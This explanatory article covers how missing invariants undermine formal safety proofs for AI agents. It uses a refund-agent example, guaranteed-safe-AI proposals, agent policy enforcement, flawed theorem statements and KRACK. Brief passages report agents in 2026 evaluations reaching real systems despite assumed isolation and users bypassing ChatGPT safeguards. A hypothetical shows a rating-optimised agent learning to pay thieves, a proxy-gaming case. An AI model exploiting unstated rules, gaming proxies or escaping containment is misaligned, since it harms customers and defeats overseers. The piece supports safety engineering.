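# Incomplete safety specifications: how missing invariants in formally specified AI systems are found

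## What does a safety proof about an AI system establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a computer system behaves as a written description requires. Engineers have applied it for decades to circuits, device drivers and aircraft controllers, and some researchers now want the safety of AI systems to rest on it as well. Its appeal is that a proof covers every situation its model allows, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof establishes only the properties that the description states or implies. If people need the system to meet any other condition, the system can still do harm even when the proof is correct.

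Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A language model reads customers' messages and proposes refunds, and ordinary program code checks each proposal, then pays or refuses it. The safety proof is about this code. It assumes that the model may propose anything, so the guarantee holds even when the model is confused or a customer has manipulated it.

### States, runs and invariants

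The *state* of the refund agent at a given moment is the value of everything its formal description keeps track of: the orders and their prices, the refunds paid so far today, the cards that received them. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins at the initial one and moves on by permitted steps, such as a new order, a payment or the turn of midnight. An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The shop has proved two:

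1. No single refund exceeds the price of its order.
2. The day's refunds total at most $10,000.

Let *a(r)* be the amount of a refund *r*, *p(r)* the price of its order, and *D* the set of refunds paid today. The first invariant is *a(r) ≤ p(r)* for every refund *r*, and the second is *Σ a(r) ≤ 10,000*, summed over *D*.

These two lines are the agent's *safety specification*, the formal written conditions that a system must meet to count as safe. (Other specifications also constrain the order of events, such as by requiring a customer's confirmation before any payment.) The *world model* is the mathematical description of the surroundings on which the proof relies. In this model, customers may ask for anything at any time, an order's price stays fixed after the sale, and the payment service moves exactly the amount it is instructed to move. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether the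 system satisfies the specification relative to that model.

To check the second invariant, the verifier first confirms that the day's starting total, zero, is within the limit. It then considers every step that could follow from any state in which the total is within the limit. Only a payment raises the total, and the code pays only after confirming that the old total plus the new amount is at most $10,000. Every such step therefore keeps the total within the limit, so no run of any length can exceed it. Other verifiers, known as model checkers, search all the paths through the state space for a violation of a formula such as "always *p*". Easterbrook (2012), in lecture notes on these tools, warns that model checking does not guarantee correctness.

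### What the refund agent's proof leaves out

The shop needs at least three more conditions, and its specification has none of them.

- **One refund per order.** The code checks this before it pays. The specification does not mention it.
- **Money returns to the card that paid.** Neither the code nor the specification requires this, though normal traffic obeys it, because customers ordinarily want their money back where it came from.
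- **Messages to a customer reveal nothing about other customers.** The model has no variable for the content of messages, so nobody could even write this condition down in the model's terms.

Suppose a customer buys something for $40 and the agent refunds that order ten times. Each refund is $40, which does not exceed the price, so the first invariant holds. The ten together come to $400, far below $10,000, so the second holds too. The customer has received $400 for a $40 purchase and the specification has no objection. (It would have none until the 251st refund, since 250 refunds of $40 come to exactly $10,000.)

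A specification implies a property only if every run that satisfies the specification also has the property. The run above satisfies the specification but breaks the one-refund rule, which is enough to show that the specification does not imply the rule. The rule is therefore a *missing invariant*, a condition that people need the system to keep but that the specification neither states nor implies.

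The current code would not produce the ten refunds, because it includes a check that prevents them. But the proof does not depend on that check, so a programmer could delete it while tidying up and the verifier would still accept the code. The card problem is worse, because the current code would let the agent send $40 to a stranger's card, and a run in which that happens satisfies both invariants.

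A *complete* specification rejects every unacceptable behaviour, and a *sound* one rejects no acceptable behaviour. This sense of completeness is unrelated to Gödel's. The refund agent's specification is incomplete in at least three places, and the shop cannot learn that from the proof, which compares the code only with the specification.

### Verification, validation and the requirements formula

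Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification describes what people need. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm put the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Pezze and Young point out in their textbook on software testing that a program is correct only relative to a specification, and that validation against people's actual requirements "necessarily involves human judgment".

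The most exact account of how the two fit together comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with working out what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), which, by Zave's own account, makes it possible to say exactly when the job of requirements engineering is finished. It uses three kinds of statement, for which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives short definitions. A requirement *R* expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. A domain assumption *W* describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification *S* is something that a machine can implement directly and that supports the requirements. The three must stand in this relation:

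*W, S ⊢ R*

*R* must follow from *W* and *S* together. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes the same formula with *E*, for environment, in place of *W*, and insists that the deduction use no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about the world, that fact belongs in *W*, where people can examine and question it.

Requirements (*R*) concern the world, often parts that the machine never touches, while a specification (*S*) may mention only events and states at the boundary, which the machine can sense or control. Jackson gives the example of a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but no controller of an ordinary lift can satisfy it, because the buttons and floor sensors do not show who pressed what or who left.

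Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the example of a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the motor is speeding up. The controller has no direct access to the motor or the brake; it can only read a sensor variable and set a control variable. Its specification is therefore to set the brake variable to "off" if the sensor variable reads "up". This specification implies the requirement under two assumptions, that the sensor reads "up" exactly when the motor is speeding up, and that the brake releases exactly when its variable is "off". But the driver wants the brake to release when she means to drive away, and proving that it will takes another assumption, that the motor speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator. This assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioning also makes the motor speed up. The brake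 then releases although nobody intends to drive away, and the controller has still met its specification.

Let *R* be the requirement that no customer gets back more than they paid for an order. The refund agent can violate *R* either because *S* is too weak or because *W* is false. The two proved invariants do not imply *R*, as the ten refunds show. If the one-refund rule is added to *S*, *R* follows, provided that *W* includes the assumption that the recorded price is what the customer paid. There is then at most one refund, and it is at most the price, which is what the customer paid. Now suppose the shop starts accepting discount vouchers, and a customer pays $25 for an order with a recorded price of $40. A full refund gives the customer $15 too much. *S* still holds and the proof about the code is still valid, but *W* is now false because the recorded price is no longer what the customer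 paid.

So a proof about the program covers only *S*. Easterbrook (2004), in teaching slides adapted from Jackson, gives two criteria for verification and two for validation. For verification, the program, on its computer, must satisfy the specification, and the specification, given the domain properties, must satisfy the requirements. For validation, we ask whether we discovered all the important requirements and whether we discovered all the relevant domain properties. The shop's proof establishes the first of the four. If *W* and *R* were written out formally, a verifier could check the second as well. A missing invariant falls under the third, which a verifier can't check because nobody has written the invariant down. Real systems have failed in this way, with software that did what its specification said.

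### Guaranteed safe AI

The main proposal to base AI safety on proofs of this kind is called *guaranteed safe AI*. In their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the name for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

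The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation continues. The AI system can be built by any method, and its internals can be uninterpretable, as long as the verifier and the world model together establish the result.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model makes it possible to verify relations between a system's inputs and *outcomes*, not only between its inputs and outputs. In the formula's terms, the proof now includes *W*, and what they call a safety specification is closer to *R* than to *S*. An adequate world model of the shop would include the vouchers, and a specification about customers' money would then expose the overpayment.

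It would not expose a requirement that nobody had written. Their formal definition has three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover all potential future effects that are "relevant to the safety specification". Because the model is judged against the specification, an omission from the specification can allow a related omission from the model. For example, the text of a message has no bearing on either of the refund agent's two invariants, so a model without message text meets the third condition. The first condition does rule out an incomplete specification in theory, but the verifier cannot check whether that condition is met.

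Dalrymple and colleagues account for doubt about the world model with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then a system with a proof covering *n* steps satisfies its specification in reality with probability at least *(1 − ε)ⁿ*. For an error rate of one in 10,000 and a thousand steps, the bound is about 90%. It applies only to the written specification and doesn't account for the chance that the specification is missing something.

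They also rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that encodes everything humans might want, in every context). Level 3 covers hand-written conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. The refund agent's two invariants belong at this level, as does much of what people verify today.

### Which parts of AI systems have formal specifications

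Formal safety specifications have been used longest for automatic controllers. Writing them is routine, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and they typically set a geometrical condition, such as that a robot avoids collisions with at least a stated probability or that a drone stays within a safe region. For small neural networks, the usual specification relates inputs to outputs, for instance by requiring that no slight change to an image changes its label. No comparable specification exists for a whole language model, because requirements such as "never give harmful advice" have no agreed formal meaning. Recent work therefore proves properties about the code the model writes and the actions it takes, rather than about the model itself.

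In the method that *interwhen* (2026) describes, a language model turns a company's written policy into a formal specification. The model then writes checking programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, together with a proof that each program agrees with the specification. The proof does not show that the specification, which the model also wrote, agrees with the policy. *Soteria* (2026) applies proof to an agent's plans. Before a plan runs, a verifier called Dafny checks that every call to a tool (a function the agent can use, such as one that cancels a booking) meets that tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible execution complies with the policy.

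Amazon's cloud division already sells a service that enforces rules on an AI agent's actions, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway outside the agent's own code intercepts each tool call and allows or denies it according to rules in a formal language called Cedar. Customers can write their policies in ordinary English, and the service converts them to Cedar. In an example about a refund tool, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500. The gateway would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Enforcing the rule perfectly does not reveal this small, harmless mismatch, so someone has to read the English and the formula side by side.

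*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports trials of such rules on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, covering bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments. In 105 of 492 pairings of a task with a language model, the enforcement engine blocked at least one action over four trials. Rules derived from written policies also need checking. *NOMOS* (2026) found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 candidate retail rules. One retail rule, if enforced, would have made every conversation impossible to complete, because it blocked the tools a customer needs to authenticate. The *NOMOS* checks need no prover and take milliseconds, but they examine only the extracted rules and don't compare them with the policy text, so they can't detect a rule that nobody extracted.

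Some of the refund agent's missing properties have close counterparts in this work. The one-refund rule requires memory of earlier actions, and Amazon has added "temporal policies" that also take earlier actions into account. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of Amazon's announcement, describes rules that track an agent's spending in a session and block the next purchase once spending reaches the budget. A rule that checks only one session's history would still miss a customer who requested a second refund in a new session.

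*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formalizes the rule about the card almost word for word. The specification for its system, Agent-C, compares the destination of each refund with the payment method on record for the order. In one trial, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account that had not paid for the order and threatened to complain. The agent refused and passed the case to a human. The formal rule also allows refunds to a gift card, because that shop's policy does, so a rule that allowed refunds only to the card that paid would have been wrong there. The specification could include this exception because the retailer's policy was in writing. The refund agent's shop has no written rule about refund destinations to translate.

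Secrecy about other customers is harder, though perhaps more feasible than it looks. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for an agent that books flights. Sixteen of them, including the protection of passengers' data, have deterministic checks, which can use the agent's replies as well as its tool calls and the database. The other four, including a ban on disclosing internal pricing, required judgements about meaning, which a language model helped to make during training. Both kinds of check need the text of the reply, which the refund agent's model does not include.

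## In what ways can a safety property be missing?

The refund agent's three gaps need different repairs. The shop could add the rule about cards to its specification because its model already contains cards. It can't write the rule about other customers' secrets until the model contains message text, and even then no condition on single states can express it. Omissions fall into six kinds, and a method that finds one kind may miss another.

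### Nobody wrote the rule

In the simplest case, the model has every variable the rule needs, but nobody has written the rule. Let *c(r)* be the card that received refund *r*, and *k(r)* the card that paid for the order. The missing rule is *c(r) = k(r)* for every refund *r*. If the shop adds this rule, the verifier will reject the current code because it doesn't check that the two cards match.

The one-refund rule is harder to formalize because the model must record whether the agent has ever refunded each order. The model already keeps *D*, the set of refunds paid today, and the shop could require that no two refunds in *D* belong to the same order. That would prevent ten $40 refunds for the same order in one day, but not one $40 refund on each of ten days, because *D* is emptied at midnight.

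Carefully verified software has had gaps like this. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on the order of requests. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the other five were in specifications and verification tools. One of those five was in IronFleet's specification, which did not guarantee that the system carries out each client's request exactly once, so the proof did not rule out carrying out the same request twice.

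Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, cite the study by Fonseca and colleagues as a reason not to assume that specifications are correct. The study is also good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered, and found none.

### A stated property is too weak

A specification can address the right subject and still allow too much. The refund agent's first invariant limits each refund to the price of its order, so it allows ten refunds of $40 on a $40 order. If the shop wanted nobody to get back more than an order cost, it should have limited the total by requiring *Σ a(r) ≤ p(o)* for every order *o*, summed over all refunds *r* ever paid for *o*. This rules out the ten refunds but allows two refunds of $20, which the one-refund rule forbids. A shop whose customers return items one at a time would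 want the limit on the total.

The clearest recent examples come from mathematics, where people write unsolved problems in Lean, AI systems search for proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that a proof can pass the kernel even if the formal statement does not express the intended problem. For example, a formal version of Erdős problem 507, which concerns the smallest triangle among a set of points, allowed the same point to serve as two corners, so proofs of that version do not establish the intended result.

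In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124. The problem starts with whole numbers *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each number, we collect all the sums of its distinct powers; for 3, these are 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on. The question is whether we can reach every sufficiently large integer by adding at most one member of each collection.

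Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* has separate formal statements for two versions of the problem. In the version that Aristotle proved, the powers start at *d⁰*, which is 1. In the other, they start at *dᵏ* for a *k* of at least 1, which excludes 1.

Nguyễn (2025) brought Aristotle's proof to the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone went crazy, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website collecting these problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, and its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, which Erdős and three co-authors posed in their original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have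 meant the harder version and miswritten it in two later collections.

The formal statement also had a fault. It initially included an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection the statement came from. A proof that used this hypothesis would have covered fewer cases than the English text, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

People noticed the gap in Erdős problem 728 almost at once. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof by the AI system Aristotle on 4 January 2026, but the problem's wording on the website was vague and the proof settled only one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version should count as the problem. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version, and it could.

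Mismatches like these are common, though estimates of how common vary with who writes the statements. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a self-published evaluation, ran Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook and had it write the formal statements as well. Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its statements matched the question. Humans had reviewed the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, but an audit of 100 of them still found 14 that were unfaithful to their source. Of those 14, only three were weaker than intended, while seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty and four were impossible to prove.

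Proofs in ordinary language show the same problem. Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 conjectures that the Erdős website listed as open, and experts graded 200 candidate solutions. They judged 63 technically correct but only 13 "meaningfully correct", or 6.5% of the 200, a figure that *LeanMarathon* (2026) repeats. The other 50 were sound but did not answer the intended question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists five of the 13 as seemingly new and eight as already solved in the literature.

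Many mistakes come from conventions that a reader of the English text would not usually think about. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 when both are natural numbers. One definition in *Formal Conjectures* required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many above its degree, which are 0 and therefore even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true only because there were none (vacuous satisfaction).

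Statements that are too strong are easier to catch than statements that are too weak. A formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble the four-dimensional sphere, omitted a standard condition that excludes certain badly behaved spaces. This made the statement false, and somebody found a counterexample. Similarly, if the refund agent's specification forbade something the code rightly does, the verifier would report a failure and an engineer would investigate. If a property is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to investigate. Amaral and colleagues give the example of a program meant to return the elements common to two lists. A program that always returned an empty list would also satisfy its specification.

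### Nothing says what must stay the same

A description of what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the *frame problem* in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a computer to reason about a person who looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that the plan works, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require *mn* such statements, which is 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 facts.

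The same gap appears when engineers specify an operation by its result. Suppose the shop specifies that when the agent refunds *x* dollars on an order, the total refunded on that order rises by *x*. Code that did this and also marked the customer's other orders as refunded would satisfy the specification, but the customer could no longer get refunds on those orders.

A missing frame condition can also undermine a rule that is present. The refund agent's first invariant compares a refund with the recorded price of the order. If the code raised the recorded price from $40 to $400 and then refunded $400, the invariant would still hold. The shop's world model rules this out by assuming that prices stay fixed after a sale. But if the code can write to the price field, that assumption is about the code as well as the world, and the shop needs to prove it.

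Verification languages can reduce this burden. In Dafny, the verifier that *Soteria* uses, a programmer lists the existing objects that an operation may modify, and the verifier checks that every other existing object stays the same, so nobody has to write the 1,000 statements. But the list doesn't restrict what changes within a listed object. An operation that may modify an order may change its price as well as its refund record, unless the programmer names the permitted fields or adds a condition about the price.

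A general ban on other changes would not suit an agent that acts in the world. Every refund also alters a bank balance, creates a log entry and sends the customer an email. Some of these side effects are harmless and some are intended, so somebody has to decide which changes to forbid.

### The model lacks the variable

A rule can also be missing because the model has no way to express it, as with the refund agent's rule about secrecy. Nobody can spot such a gap by checking combinations of the existing variables, because the relevant variable isn't among them. The shop first has to notice that messages can do harm.

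A flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, shows how serious such a gap can be. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake. Each side contributes a random number, and both combine these numbers with a secret they already share to compute a fresh session key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then uses it to encrypt each packet it sends. Each packet gets a new number, called a *nonce*, and the cipher uses the key and nonce to generate the stream of bits that hides the packet's contents.

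Both parts of this design had security proofs. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post on the flaw, reports that He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2005 that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other researchers had proved that the encryption methods are highly secure as long as no nonce repeats. Vanhoef's slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) add that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

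In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described an attack, usually called KRACK, that works against the handshake all the same:

1. The attacker sits between the phone and the access point and lets the first three messages through. The phone installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point, which has had no answer, sends the third message again.
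3. The phone accepts the repeated message and installs the same key a second time. This resets its nonce to the starting value.
4. The phone encrypts its next packets with nonces that it has already used under the same key.

Repeated nonces are dangerous because the same key and nonce produce the same stream of bits, *s*. Encryption combines *s* with each message using an operation written ⊕, so messages *m₁* and *m₂* become *m₁ ⊕ s* and *m₂ ⊕ s*. Combining the two encrypted packets with ⊕ cancels *s* and leaves *m₁ ⊕ m₂*. An attacker who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other without learning the key.

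The attack leaves both theorems true. As the handshake proof guaranteed, the session key stays secret, and the phone and the access point are still talking to the partners they think they are. The encryption theorem also holds, since it guarantees security only if nonces never repeat. The missing condition, which would have connected the two theorems, was that a device installs each session key only once. The model behind the handshake proof stopped once the two sides had agreed on a key, so it could not express when a device installs the key or what happens to the nonce.

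In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new attack variants that got around their own countermeasures, and they proposed better ones. Other researchers later built a formal model that included nonces and allowed the attacker to exploit their reuse. The attacks appeared in the model without the countermeasures, but with certain countermeasures in place, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. Formal verification could therefore deal with the flaw once the model contained the relevant variables, but Vanhoef and Piessens had found it first by studying how real devices behave.

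### An assumption about the surroundings is unstated or false

KRACK also involved a false assumption, because the encryption proof relied on nonces never repeating, but the handshake allowed nonces to repeat. Unlike with a missing rule, the specification may be adequate when an assumption is missing, as in the example of the shop's vouchers.

Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were of this sort. The proof for Chapar, for instance, assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice. But the code that connected Chapar to a real network used UDP, which can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could leave the stored data inconsistent. In several AI evaluations in 2026, the designers also wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated from the internet, and the agents reached real systems.

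Some assumptions are hard to get right even after somebody has thought of them. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) discusses the UK Highway Code rule that drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a driverless car obeys this rule depends on what other drivers do. If the model lets them accelerate without limit, the car can never safely pull out, but if it assumes they keep a steady speed, the proof does not cover cases where one speeds up. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the safety of the whole system is in question whenever such an assumption fails.

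A condition of this kind was missing in an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the investigation report that Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, the car's software mistook the impact for a collision from the side. The car then pulled over, out of the way of traffic, as its designers had intended after such a collision, and dragged the woman about 20 feet before it stopped again. Nobody had formally proved the car safe, so the accident is not evidence against proofs, but a formal specification could easily have had the same gap.

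After a collision, a driverless car is usually safer at the side of the road than in the middle, but moving there is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. Cruise's software also made perception errors, misjudging the impact and losing track of the woman, so the exact wording of the missing condition matters. The car would have stayed still under a rule that it must not move until it has established that nobody is there, but not under a rule that it must not move if it detects a person underneath, because the software did not detect her. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision.

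### The rule compares different runs

If the shop adds the text of messages to its model, it can write an invariant that no message to one customer contains another customer's name, address or card number. This invariant is useful, but it doesn't cover everything a message can reveal.

Ana and Ben are two of the agent's customers. In one run, Ben and others have received $9,980 in refunds by noon. Ana asks for a $40 refund, which would take the total over $10,000, so the agent tells her to try again tomorrow. In another run, Ben has asked for nothing and the total is only $3,000, so the agent pays Ana the $40. Neither message mentions Ben, and both of the agent's proved invariants hold in both runs, but the reply Ana gets depends on what other customers did. If she knows roughly how much customers other than Ben received, she can infer from the refusal that Ben got a large refund.

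Strict secrecy requires that Ana see the same messages in any two runs in which she does the same things. If *in(t)* is everything Ana does in run *t* and *out(t)* is everything she sees, the rule is:

*for all runs t and t′, if in(t) = in(t′), then out(t) = out(t′)*

No invariant over single states can express this rule. Such an invariant would have to hold in every state of an agent that keeps Ben's affairs secret, and fail in some state of an agent that doesn't. An agent that always tells Ana to try again tomorrow keeps the secret, because her reply never depends on Ben, so every state in the first run must satisfy the invariant. An agent that always pays Ana at once would sometimes break the daily limit, but it would also reveal nothing about Ben, so every state in the second run must satisfy the invariant too. The real agent behaves like one of these two agents in every run, so all its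 states satisfy the invariant even though it reveals something about Ben.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in *Hyperproperties* (2010) for requirements that apply to a system's runs taken together. An ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs is in that set (*T ⊆ P*, where *T* is the set of all the system's runs). A hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, and a system satisfies it if *T* is one of those sets (*T ∈ H*). A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, and so is a requirement that the agent treat customers in the same circumstances alike.

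A verifier can still check many hyperproperties. To check secrecy, an engineer can pair two copies of the agent, give both the same requests from Ana and let everything else differ. The condition that Ana's messages match is then an ordinary invariant of the pair. But somebody has to know that the comparison is needed, and a recording of a single run can't show a violation.

The example also shows that the shop might not want strict secrecy. As long as the agent pays refunds first come, first served from a shared daily limit, Ana can learn something about the other customers from a refusal. The shop could give each customer a separate limit, or it could accept this small leak and write an exception into the rule.

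### Gödel's incompleteness and undecidability are different problems

An incomplete specification is a different problem from the incompleteness that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. He showed that if a formal theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, then some sentence in its language can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. The one-refund rule would be easy to prove, because the code already makes the check, but it is absent from the specification. If the shop adds the rule, that gap is closed for good, whereas adding Gödel's unprovable sentence to the theory as an axiom produces a new theory with another unprovable sentence.

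A specification can also be incomplete where Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete in Gödel's sense, meaning that every sentence in it can be proved or refuted. The refund agent's two invariants only add and compare amounts of money, so with amounts in cents and any fixed number of refunds, they can be stated in Presburger's arithmetic. Yet ten refunds on one order still satisfy both invariants.

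Undecidability limits how well a verifier can check properties that somebody has already stated. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A verifier that never gives a wrong answer must therefore give no answer for some programs. A property can be missing even when undecidability is not an obstacle. If the shop limits the number of orders and counts money in cents, the refund agent has a finite number of states. A model checker could in principle settle any stated invariant by examining them all, but it would not check the one-refund rule, because nobody has stated it.

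## What does optimisation do to whatever the specification leaves out?

The refund agent has no rule that money must return to the card that paid, but this rarely matters while it handles requests as they come. Suppose the shop then trains the language model to earn high satisfaction ratings. Some customers who ask for a refund to a different card are thieves, and a thief who gets one will give a top rating. If the model tries many ways of handling requests and training reinforces the ones that earn the best ratings, it will learn to grant these requests, even though the code is unchanged and both proved invariants still hold.

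*Optimisation* is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. If a specification leaves out a rule, a program that doesn't optimise will break that rule only by chance, but one that does will tend to break it whenever doing so raises the score, even if it has no goal of causing harm. The damage from an omission therefore depends on how often what people left out conflicts with what they asked for.

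### A model of an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this question using a model in which a human sets a goal and a robot pursues it. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s₁*, …, *s_L*), called attributes. The human's utility *U(s)* is continuous and rises when any attribute rises. She can't list everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a *proxy objective* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and also rises with each attribute it includes.

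The attributes compete for resources. A state is possible only if *C(s) ≤ 0*, where *C* is a continuous function that rises with every attribute, like the price of a basket of goods minus the budget. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum, *bᵢ*. The robot moves the world smoothly through possible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there isn't one. The results require no other assumptions about how the robot works, so they apply to any method of optimisation.

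**Theorem 1.** If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

To see why, suppose one omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, so the optimisation could not have ended there.

The outcome may be tolerable even when an omitted attribute is at its minimum. Theorem 2 describes when the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is impossible or worth less than *u*.

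**Theorem 2.** The condition holds if and only if, for every level *u*, every proxy of this kind and every attribute it omits, optimisation eventually brings utility down to *u* or below, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. (If the proxy score fluctuates instead of converging, utility may recover for a while but keeps falling back.)

The proof starts from the possible states worth at least *u*. Because they form a closed and bounded set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute, if that attribute is above its minimum, and use the freed budget to raise one that the proxy includes. The resulting state scores higher than every state worth at least *u*, so it is worth less than *u*. As the robot approaches the best possible score, it therefore passes that maximum, and utility drops below *u*. Conversely, if the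 condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can push as high as possible while repeatedly returning to states worth at least *u*.

### Four attributes with numbers

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure.

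Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget, as 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If it raises the first two attributes evenly and lowers the last two evenly, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

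At first, a small gain in revenue and engagement reduces diversity and well-being by only a seventh as much, so the trade raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, the exchange is one for one. By (7, 7, 1, 1), each further unit of revenue and engagement takes away seven units of diversity and well-being. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy score lowers utility from 16 to 14.14, below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

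This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which Dalrymple and colleagues give as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The proxy and the utility rose together until the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5), so anyone watching up to that point might have concluded that the proxy was safe to optimise.

The loss is small here because diversity and well-being stop at 0. Removing that minimum alone would not increase the loss, because −3 has the same square as 3 and so uses just as much of the budget. Theorem 2 requires that lowering an attribute always frees some of the budget. To meet that condition, suppose diversity and well-being can turn negative and each unit below zero adds one unit to the budget. With a minimum of −50, the system ends at (10, 10, −50, −50) and utility is −80. With a minimum of −350, it ends at (20, 20, −350, −350) and utility is −660, although the proxy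 score has only doubled from 20 to 40.

### Objectives and invariants

The refund agent's two invariants don't give it a reason to act, since it could satisfy both by refusing every refund. Invariants separate permitted states from forbidden ones, but they don't rank the permitted states. The objective does, and an agent that optimises it looks for the highest-ranked state that the invariants permit, even if that state breaks a rule nobody wrote into the specification.

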